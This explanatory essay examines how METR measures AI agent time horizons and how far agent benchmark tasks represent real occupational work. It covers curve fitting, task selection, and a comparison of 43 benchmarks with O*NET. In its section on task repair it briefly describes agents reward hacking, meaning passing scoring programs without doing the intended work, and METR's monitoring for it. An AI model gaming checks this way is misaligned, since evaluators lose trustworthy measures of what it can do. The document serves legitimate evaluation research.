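# How well the tasks in AI agent benchmarks represent real occupational work

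## How time horizons are measured and why the choice of tasks matters

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a code editor, to work through a task in many steps without human guidance. Developers and outside evaluators rate agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmark results are percentages, which are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. The time horizon is instead the human completion time at which an agent's predicted success rate equals a stated level, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

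METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed people on a set of software and research tasks, ran language models on the same tasks, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The name misleads many readers, because a four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the agent works. METR notes on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

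### Timing people, scoring agents, fitting a curve

A horizon suite is a set of tasks, each with a human completion time. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Kwa and colleagues left out the failed attempts because many people failed for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as giving up early to move on to better-paying tasks. They acknowledge that this probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are.

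These times are imprecise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks in METR's enlarged suite rely on an expert's estimate because they lack a usable measurement. METR (2026), in a March research note on modelling assumptions, estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. Times also depend on who does the task. One real bug in METR's own code took a maintainer of that code 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81.

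The agents then attempt each task several times (eight in the original paper), and a program scores every run. Some tasks are scored only as pass or fail. For the others, METR sets a threshold meant to match human performance, and a run that reaches it counts as a success.

The last step turns all these passes and fails into one number. For each agent, a logistic regression fits a length–success curve, which relates a task's human time to the agent's chance of success:

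logit p = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's human time and h is the 50% time horizon. Logit p, the log-odds of success, is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. The slope, β, is how much the log-odds of success fall with each doubling of human time. The regression finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely.

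METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on its original suite. At that slope, each doubling of human time cuts the odds of success to about 55% of what they were. (METR's research note writes the formula with natural logarithms, where the same slope comes out at about 0.87.)

For an agent with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6, a one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon. Its log-odds of success are therefore 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the predicted success rate is 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so its log-odds are −1.2 and the predicted success rate is 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are 1.39. That is 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes.

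The horizon on its own leaves a lot open, as a second agent with the same h and a slope of 0.25 makes plain:

| Human time | Success at slope 0.6 | Success at slope 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% | 62% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 44% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 38% |
| 80% horizon | 48 minutes | 5 minutes |

Both agents have a four-hour horizon, but an employer who needs work done correctly 80% of the time could give the first agent tasks nearly ten times as long as the second. METR also used a slope of 0.25 as a cutoff in its comparison of domains. If more than half of the models on a benchmark had slopes below 0.25, METR judged the link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful.

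### A horizon belongs to an agent and a set of tasks together

The 50% success rate used to define a time horizon is largely an average over tasks the agent can do and tasks it cannot, rather than its chance of success on every task. METR reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeds every time on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and fails every time on another third. Its results vary from run to run only on the remaining third. The average success rate therefore changes when the proportions of tasks the agent can and cannot do change.

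Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, formally define the time horizon in terms of a distribution of tasks. An agent's success curve plots its average success rate on tasks drawn from that distribution against the time the tasks take humans. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. The horizon is undefined without a task distribution because there is nothing to average over.

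Suppose the agent from the example earned its four-hour horizon on tasks with precise instructions, and that its log-odds of success are 1.2 lower at every length on tasks with vague instructions. Its horizon on the vague tasks would be one hour. If three quarters of the tasks at each length were precise, its horizon would be about 2 hours 50 minutes. With half precise it would be two hours, and with one quarter, about 1 hour 25 minutes. The numbers are invented, but each of the five horizons is correct for the same agent on a different mix of tasks.

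Real estimates of time horizons also change when the tasks change. In January, METR (2026) reported that re-estimating the same models on its enlarged task suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR thought it likely that the new tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. When METR recomputed horizons using only the tasks it had never made public, most models shifted by 5 to 10%, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes because it had scored unusually well on a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. Differences between domains are far larger. Using similar methods, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its visual interface than for software and reasoning problems.

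### Target population, sampling frame and representative sample

In survey statistics terms, the target population is all the work that a result is meant to describe, and the sampling frame is the list or source from which the tasks are drawn. A representative sample includes each kind of work in proportion to its share of the target population.

Suppose a bank wants to know how an agent would have done on all the work its software engineers did last year. That work is the target population. The bank cannot list all of it, so it draws tasks at random from its issue tracker, which becomes the sampling frame. The sample represents the tickets fairly, but it represents the year's work less well, because nobody opens a ticket for talking a colleague out of a bad design or working out what a client meant. A bigger sample would not help, since this work is not in the frame. The bank would also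 have to decide whether to measure the share of work the agent can do in tasks or in hours. The two can differ a great deal when some tasks take a minute and others a week.

A task suite for measuring time horizons needs to match the target population's mix of tasks at each length, but not how often each length occurs. The length–success curve gives the success rate for tasks that take humans a given time, so a suite can include many more eight-hour tasks than a normal working month does without changing the curve being estimated. If the suite's four-hour tasks are tidier than those in the target population, however, the horizon will be wrong for that population no matter how many tasks the suite includes.

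The number of tasks at each length affects the measured time horizon, although in principle it should not change the true curve. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so results at one task length affect it at all other lengths. The essay *How to game the METR plot* gives the case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but received a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. Results on short tasks can also lower the 50% horizon. In its March note, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although this could only improve the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to allow for failures on trivial tasks. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

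METR also groups similar tasks into families and weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This keeps near-duplicates from dominating. But the weights depend on how many variants METR happened to write, not on how common that kind of work is in real jobs.

The published error bars also don't cover the gap between the task suite and the target population. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computes such intervals by resampling task families, tasks and runs from its own results thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. This measures how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. In its March note, METR considers this the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.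 Resampling can't account for kinds of work that the suite lacks, so an interval could be narrow and still be wrong for the work a reader has in mind.

### Three populations that readers confuse

The narrowest candidate is the population of well-specified, self-contained software tasks. Someone new to the project can start one of these tasks from the written instructions, and a program can check the answer. One of METR's tasks, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files.

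Software engineers do much more than the kinds of tasks in the original suite. Some of their work depends on what an employee already knows, such as which part of the code tends to break, or whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch today or a proper fix next month. Much of what they do involves other people, but none of the tasks in the suite required cooperating or competing with humans or other agents. Kwa and colleagues say that their tasks do not perfectly represent an average stretch of work by researchers and software engineers.

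Computer-based work as a whole is an even broader category, which includes what accountants, lawyers, designers and managers do at a screen. Researchers could sample it using O*NET, the US government's database of occupational tasks. No task in METR's original suite required a mouse.

METR says its time horizons describe only well-specified, self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its measurements page, a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do every intellectual task a person with little background knowledge could do in two hours, and an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

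Even this modest claim lacks a sampling frame. In a January note on the metric's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors writes that the task distribution behind the suite is "not super well-defined", and that different reasonable ways of extending it to very long tasks could give quite different trends. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on evidence about the acceleration of AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

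The choice of tasks matters because forecasts of automation and assessments of AI risk extend the trend to work that was not sampled. Kwa and colleagues projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and said that they could not rule out catastrophic harm from such a system. Their forecast covers software tasks, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people who share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Horizons on other work may be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on AI performance inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the company data, though some of that gap may come from the extrapolation itself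 rather than the tasks.

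## How the tasks in horizon suites are written and chosen

METR's first suite combined three sets of tasks. The largest was 97 tasks from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a benchmark of software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. The other 66, which METR calls software atomic actions (SWAA), take people between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them because it needed tasks easy enough for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kwa and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench, so METR could not have traced its trend back to 2019 without the very short tasks.

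### Where the tasks come from

HCAST's lead author, David Rein of METR, explained the focus on software in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR's main worry is that AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up sharply, which depends on their skill at software engineering and machine learning. Software is also easier to test, because a program can check whether code works but not whether a short story is good. Rein added, "We're software engineers." The reason he considered sketchiest was that AI developers concentrate on these areas, so results there show what their training methods can do. He accepted that these results overstate how good AI is at other things.

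METR staff write tasks, and METR has also offered a bounty for tasks. In its January announcement of the enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, METR lists the bounty's requirements as one of the places where it has described how it selects tasks. Neither that announcement nor the original paper breaks down the tasks by author, so it is unclear what share came from staff, contractors and outside contributors. Rein said that METR can also find existing tasks and adapt them to its testing software, which gives more confidence that they represent work people really do.

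### What a task has to contain

Each HCAST task has written instructions, from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs long; starter files, usually code, data or documentation; and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring restricts the form of a solution, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and leaves less need for judgement. Models were better with text than with images when METR built the suite, so most tasks need no vision, and an agent can complete every task by typing commands into a terminal. METR keeps most of the tasks private to keep them out of models' training data.

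A task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR explains on its results page that 1,000 one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers what they already tried.

The tasks vary widely. One SWAA question lists four files and asks which is most likely to contain a password. One nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation.

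One of the RE-Bench tasks starts with a damaged language model. Language models store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment, and METR has shuffled these lists so that they are matched to the wrong words. The agent has to restore as much of the model's original performance as possible, either by looking for statistical traces of the original order or by training the model further until it adapts. The scoring program measures how well the repaired model predicts a collection of web text. Rein said that the RE-Bench tasks take machine-learning engineers roughly eight hours to do decently well.

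For another long task, METR modified MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The agent has to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Researchers have published attacks on the original version, so the agent has to pick the right one and adapt it. Rein thought that METR had only estimated the task's length, without timing a human on it. He also said that the task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. Measuring tasks by human time puts this one on the same scale as a day of ordinary debugging, although the two require quite different abilities.

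### Testing, timing and repair

METR had someone complete each task at least once from the instructions, to confirm that people could do it. METR staff made many of these first attempts, which do not count towards the human times. Contractors then attempted the tasks under timed conditions, and succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. METR matches people to tasks by hand, and Rein said that it can misjudge the match, for instance by picking someone who has never used a tool the task depends on.

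For RE-Bench, METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, rather than timing how long they took to reach a target. The pass mark for agents was the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. Participants could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The recorded length of a short task therefore includes time spent on the test procedure as well as on the work itself.

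ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, measured how uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons and their doubling time. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

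SWAA originally had 71 questions, but the ones that more than one person got wrong were discarded, which left 66. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of the first suite's 170 tasks and changed 53 others, which means it dropped or altered 40% of the suite within a year. Usually the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or an agent could easily pass by reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the intended work. Among the 53 changed tasks, 27 had only their task definition changed, 13 only their human time, and 13 both.

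Some of these faults appear only when agents attempt the tasks. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for reward hacking in agents' runs, and several people then review the suspicious ones. It also looks for spurious failures, but mainly on a small separate set of development tasks. These checks probably catch a scoring program that is too generous sooner than one that is too strict.

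### How much each part counts

The family weights described earlier change the balance between the three sets. The 97 HCAST tasks belong to 46 families, one of which consists of crossword puzzles of different sizes. The 66 SWAA questions belong to only five: choosing files, deciding which team should investigate an alert, deciding how to handle a request, completing code and doing simple arithmetic. SWAA makes up 39% of the tasks in the first suite, but because it has so few families, it carries at most a quarter of the weight in the fit. Kwa and colleagues found that the long-run trend barely changed when they used different weights.

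The division into families is also METR's own judgement. It counts crosswords as one family, for instance, but alerts and requests as two.

### From Time Horizon 1.1 to the November 2026 update

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that it had left out of the first suite and that later passed its quality checks. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but those with measured human times fell from six to five, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

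METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the larger suite as already nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents succeeded at most of it. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, pointed out that the suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR had more often guessed how long the very long ones take humans. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, thought that her colleagues might struggle to write hard enough new software tasks from a similar distribution.

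METR published its next major update, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, on November 20, 2026. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

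The new doubling time is about 110 days, which falls between the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models released since 2023 and the 89 days it gave for those released since 2024. A closer comparison is hard because both the models and the tasks have changed. The previous change of suite had shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Some of the new tasks require judgement, according to Newsroom America. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR researchers to score, and METR staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models have improved at evaluation design, and METR now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal gives a harsher summary, in which no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work.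 Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

These tasks cover a part of research that the earlier suites mostly left out, but METR still chose them. METR's staff design AI evaluations for a living. That makes them good judges of the results, but it does not show how common or important such work is in AI research generally.

### What METR says about selection

Thomas Kwa, who led the original paper with Ben West, wrote in METR's January note on the limitations of time horizons that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. He said METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but accepted that selection bias was still possible. METR's approach is therefore at least partly difficulty-seeking construction, which means writing or keeping tasks because current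 models fail them.

Kwa and colleagues criticised benchmarks whose makers select tasks that are harder for models than for people, because this biases comparisons between the two. They wrote that most HCAST tasks were designed to be realistic rather than as difficult as possible.

The two positions are compatible, because there is more than one way to favour hard tasks. Kwa and colleagues gave Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, as an example of filtering, in which the makers test candidate questions on leading models and use the results to select hard ones. Kwa's note describes no such filter at METR, and the SWAA questions were written without running any models on them. Where METR does prefer hard tasks, it seems to apply that preference earlier, when choosing which ideas to build. A task chosen that way can still be realistic, but it may not be typical of realistic tasks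 of the same length.

Kwa had earlier said, more confidently, that in his opinion the suite was fairly representative of software tasks that are well-defined, measurable, low-context (doable without prior knowledge of the project) and need no graphical interface. He said METR had not tried to make it a perfectly stratified sample of such tasks, but it was diverse enough that he worried much more about whether tasks like these resemble real work than about how they were sampled. He also guessed that horizons on most other software tasks would be within a factor of about ten of the suite's.

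It is hard to check whether the suite is fairly representative of well-defined, low-context software tasks without a list of such tasks to compare it with. All the new tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 came from HCAST and most of the old ones stayed, so the shifts in measured horizons described earlier are some evidence that the choice of tasks matters even within this category. METR said such changes were natural when it updated its tasks without "a rigid selection criteria", and that the update had shown how important it was to define the distribution it wanted to measure.

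### Incentives and blind spots of the people who write tasks

Cost is the best-documented influence on how tasks are written and chosen. Kwa wrote that METR did the least work it could to establish a sufficiently robust result, because writing and timing tasks were both very expensive. The suite has few tasks in which a single mistake can ruin hours of work, partly because METR would have to pay for more human attempts at them.

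What staff know and care about also has a documented influence on the tasks. Rein explained the focus on software partly by risk and partly by what software engineers find easy to measure. A team of nurses or accountants with the same budget would have built a different suite.

How tasks written by METR's staff differ from those written by paid contributors can only be inferred. The staff watch models fail every week, so they probably know the models' current weaknesses well and could write tasks that target them without running any tests. Outside contributors may target those weaknesses less accurately, and may bring in work from fields the staff don't know. But contributors whose payment depends on acceptance also have a reason to propose safe ideas with tidy instructions and obvious scoring rules. Both groups have to meet METR's requirements, so both will tend to leave out work that has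 no clear end or that depends on colleagues.

METR could test some of this with data it already has, by comparing agents' success rates on staff-written and outside tasks of the same length. A consistent gap would show that authorship affects measured horizons.

Some biases make the models look better. Restricting the suite to text favours them, since they were relatively better at text. Automatic scoring probably favours them too. Kwa pointed out that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, and that they train extensively on such tasks. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies build for training, which he called hard. Nobody has measured whether a preference for gradable text tasks would push horizons up more than a preference for tasks that models can't do yet would push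 them down.

### The case for choosing hard tasks

A task that every model passes, or that every model fails, doesn't help to tell them apart. Average success rates from the original paper show how quickly a set of tasks stops being useful:

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |
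| o3 | not run | 65% | 40% |

SWAA scores distinguish GPT-3 from GPT-3.5 but provide almost no information about later models. On RE-Bench, only the most recent models in the paper passed more than a small share of attempts.

If the slope of the length–success curve is known, the information that one attempt gives about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%. METR would therefore need about five attempts at a task with a 95% success rate to learn as much as it learns from one attempt at a task near the agent's horizon. At a 99% success rate, it would need about 25. Horizons double every few months, so a suite that contains only tasks for current models will soon be out of date. Because writing and timing new tasks takes a long time, there is good reason to build for models one or two years away.

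Relevance to risk is a separate argument for choosing tasks that don't represent all software work. METR wants to know whether AI systems could accelerate AI research, and most working hours, even in software, have little to do with AI research. A representative sample of software work might contain hardly any tasks like repairing a damaged language model.

Money also limits the choices. Rein estimated that timing people on HCAST cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and said that creating the tasks was harder and more expensive. METR paid people for at most eight hours per task. If METR wanted three successful attempts at a 40-hour task, and half of all attempts succeeded, it would need six attempts, or 240 hours of skilled work if nobody gave up early. That is nearly a tenth of all the human time behind the original paper. It would cost about $34,000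 at $143.61 an hour, which Kwa and colleagues use as the cost of a Google engineer.

### How far this answers the complaint that nothing was sampled

The need to tell models apart justifies including many long tasks, but it does not justify picking some eight-hour tasks over others. METR could in principle list many real projects, group them by length, and draw at random within each group, taking more from groups near the best agents' horizons. This would separate models well without anyone choosing tasks because models fail them.

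The argument from risk supports narrowing the target population to AI research work, but a sampling frame is still needed within that population. AI companies have records of what their researchers do, and tasks drawn at random from those records would be better evidence about the automation of AI research than problems that METR staff thought up.

Practical difficulty is a better explanation, at least for long projects. Real projects often need background knowledge and have no scoring program, so METR would have trouble timing outsiders on them or grading thousands of runs. These problems are manageable for shorter work. METR once took five real issues from one of its own code repositories, whether or not a program could check the solutions, and had people grade the agents' work. Staff who maintained the code took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each attempt. Grading a week-long project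 would take far longer.

Kwa et al.'s main defence is that the trend matters more than any particular model's horizon. If the suite halves every model's measured horizon, the doubling time stays the same. This works as long as the bias is constant. But tasks written in 2024 to be one or two years ahead of current models differ from tasks written that way in 2026, and the task writers know about different model weaknesses each time. The bias could therefore grow or shrink as METR adds tasks, which would change the measured trend for reasons unrelated to the models.

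METR could learn from a sample of real projects even if it couldn't use all of them. If it drew 100 projects from a list and had to discard 70 because nobody could time or score them, it would know that its horizon covered at most 30% of the projects on the list. Nobody can calculate such a limit for a hand-written suite, because there is no record of the work that never became a task.

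## How benchmark tasks compare with official lists of occupational tasks

The US Department of Labor publishes a database, the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), that describes the duties of each occupation. Comparing a benchmark with O*NET can show which kinds of work the benchmark leaves out. But O*NET lists duties rather than projects, so it can't show whether a particular eight-hour task is typical of the job. Nobody has published a list of all the projects that people do at work.

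### What the database records

O*NET recognises 1,016 occupations and has task statements for 923 of them. A task statement briefly describes one duty, such as preparing adjusting journal entries, which accountants do. According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, the current release has 18,838 statements, or about 20 for each of the 923 occupations. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation.

O*NET's task ratings come mostly from workers. The Department of Labor samples workplaces at random and gives questionnaires to people there who do the jobs it is studying, covering about 200 occupations a year. The ratings cover each task's relevance to the job, its importance and how often people do it. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. All other tasks are "supplemental". O*NET's *Task Categories* has seven options for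 frequency, from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". O*NET's *Task Ratings*, which covers 911 occupations, has no rating for how long a task takes.

Task statements are hard to compare across occupations because each one describes a single job. For comparisons, O*NET has 41 general work activities, such as "Getting Information" and "Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others", and rates how important each is in every occupation.

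Employment and pay figures apply to whole occupations. O*NET and the Bureau of Labor Statistics use the same occupational codes, so their data are easy to combine. O*NET shows 1,693,800 software developers in 2024, with a median wage of $133,080. But neither source breaks these figures down by the developers' 17 tasks, so neither shows how much pay or working time goes to fixing bugs, for example.

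### Mapping 43 benchmarks onto O*NET

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of agent benchmarks with this database. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with all 1,016 occupations in the database. They included a benchmark if the AI acts in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some of the tasks correspond to real work.

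METR's suite is not among the 43 benchmarks, and neither HCAST nor RE-Bench is listed separately. The nearest equivalents are probably SWE-bench, which consists of real issues from open-source code; Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at a command line; and MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering.

Wang and colleagues classify each task by domain and by work activity. The domains are O*NET's 23 job families (such as legal work or food preparation), which divide into occupations and then task statements. The 41 work activities, which they call skills, fall into four broad groups: information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output.

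GPT-5, a language model, classifies each benchmark task. It receives the task's instructions and a written-out version of the classification, and lists every path through the classification that applies. For example, a path might run from business and financial operations to accountants to preparing journal entries. More than three quarters of the tasks matched at least two domains, and about a third involved four or more work activities.

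To save money, the researchers ran only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks through the model. Many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, so they sampled in batches of five until new batches added almost no new categories. WorkArena, a benchmark of office chores in a web browser, contributed 300 of its 16,833 tasks. The researchers then shuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and found that the stopping point hardly changed. That test can't detect categories that occur only in unsampled tasks, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher than they report.

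Coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories that at least one benchmark task touches. In the paper's notation, slightly tidied:

c(E, T) = |φ(E)| / |P(T)|

E is the set of benchmark tasks and T is the classification. φ(E) is the set of different paths that the model assigned to those tasks, and P(T) is the set of all paths in T. The vertical bars mean the number of items in a set.

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of work activities, which correspond to 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. The published figures therefore seem to count only broad categories, although the formula refers to whole paths. One bookkeeping task is enough for all of business and financial operations to count as covered. Counting individual occupations or task statements would probably have produced much lower coverage.

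However, the 23 job families include construction, farming and other mostly physical work, so benchmarks for software agents should not be expected to reach 100%. The researchers added two benchmarks of physical tasks, but they warn that these represent such work poorly.

### How reliable the mapping is

GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2% of tasks and a valid work activity for 95.5%. Wang and colleagues had people check a sample of its answers. According to the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks and accepted 90.9% of the domains and 89.3% of the activities. According to the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and accepted 92% of the domains and 93% of the activities. It is unclear whether these were two separate checks.

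According to the appendix, the students graded labels the model had already assigned. This is an easier test than having people classify the tasks themselves and comparing their labels with the model's, because a grader may accept a plausible label without thinking of a better one.

Many of the disagreements came from vague tasks. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could count as media work because of its subject or as computing because someone has to program it. This matters for the paper's main finding, since almost anything an agent does on a computer could count as computing.

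An error rate of about 10% is too small to explain the very large concentration in computing that the researchers found, but it makes the figures for rare categories unreliable. Legal work accounts for only 0.3% of the classified examples. If the model missed or wrongly added a legal label in 0.3% of examples, the true share could be twice as high or close to zero.

### Which work the benchmarks favour

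The benchmark tasks are overwhelmingly in O*NET's computer and mathematical family, and most involve programming. Wang and colleagues put this family at 7.6% of US employment, more than twice the official figure of 3.4% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). The Bureau's figure for May 2024 was also 3.4%.

The paper does not explain the difference. The 7.6% may be a share of digital work rather than of all jobs. If all computing work and 45% of work overall were digital, computing's 3.4% of jobs would be about 7.6% of digital work. Alternatively, the researchers may have counted some jobs more than once, because O*NET splits some official occupations into several and they may have added the full job count for each. With the lower official figure, computing would be even more overrepresented in the benchmarks.

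The paper singles out three other families as heavily digital but neglected:

| Job family | Share of US jobs, May 2025 | Share of benchmark examples | Share of tasks that are digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 7.2% | 1.4% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 1.7% | 0.7% | 71% |
| Legal | 0.8% | 0.3% | 70% |

Management has the largest gap, with a share of jobs about five times its share of benchmark examples. For legal work the ratio is less than three, so its tiny share of the benchmarks partly reflects how few people work in law. Management also stands out as underrepresented when occupations are weighted by salary to measure how pay is distributed across them. Low-paid work such as personal care is underrepresented too.

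The digital shares probably overestimate what a software agent could do. A language model labelled every O*NET task as either digital or physical, with no third option for work done by talking to people. If the model labelled a manager's difficult conversation with an employee as digital because it isn't physical, that conversation would be counted in the 88%.

The sampling also affects what "concentrated" means here. WorkArena, ColBench and WebShop hold about two thirds of the 72,342 tasks but supplied only 1,460 of the 10,288 in the sample. The results therefore reflect which subjects benchmark makers choose more than what the average benchmark task is like. That is arguably the better thing to measure, because thousands of tasks generated from one template do not reflect thousands of decisions about what to test.

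The benchmarks concentrate on two work activities, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues emphasise that these account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. (They describe the total as under 5%, although the two figures add up to 5.5%.) They calculated these shares by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by the importance of each activity in that occupation. This divides employment among 41 activities, so a small share doesn't mean that few people do the activity at work. An even split would give each activity 2.4%, which makes getting information slightly more important than average and working with computers about average. The benchmarks still overrepresent both.

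The clearest gap is in tasks that require interacting with other people. Such interaction is one of the four broad groups of activities and part of most jobs, but few benchmark tasks involve it.

The researchers attribute these patterns mainly to benchmark makers' preference for convenient tasks, with clear written instructions and answers that are easy to check. METR's staff gave much the same reasons for their own choices. The paper also acknowledges a better reason to focus on programming, which is that software can do work in many other fields, so progress in programming may speed up other jobs. But a programming benchmark doesn't test whether an agent knows what a lawyer or an office manager needs the software to do.

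### Short tasks outside computing

Benchmarks can also cover a job family with trivial tasks. Wang and colleagues measured complexity by dividing recordings of agents' work into steps and counting the smallest ones. Opening a menu on a dictionary website is level 1, and implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm is level 14. Outside computing, business and office work, most domains had few or no tasks above level 6. Even in software, where the agents did comparatively well, their success rate fell sharply as complexity rose.

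The researchers chose steps over human time because the time a task takes also depends on who does it. That is a fair criticism of time horizons, since METR's bug took one person 5 minutes and another 81. But counting steps has a similar problem, because the steps come from one agent's attempt and a different agent might divide the work differently. When the researchers asked a language model to compare tasks from neighbouring levels, it judged the higher-level task more complex 82.6% of the time.

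Complex tasks usually take people longer, so the lack of them makes time horizons harder to estimate. An evaluator estimating a horizon for legal work from these benchmarks would have few tasks of the length at which current agents start to fail.

### A software developer's duties beside METR's tasks

O*NET's *Software Developers* page lists 17 duties (11 core and six supplemental) and converts their importance ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The table directly but informally compares ten of these duties with METR's first suite, which included the 46 HCAST task families.

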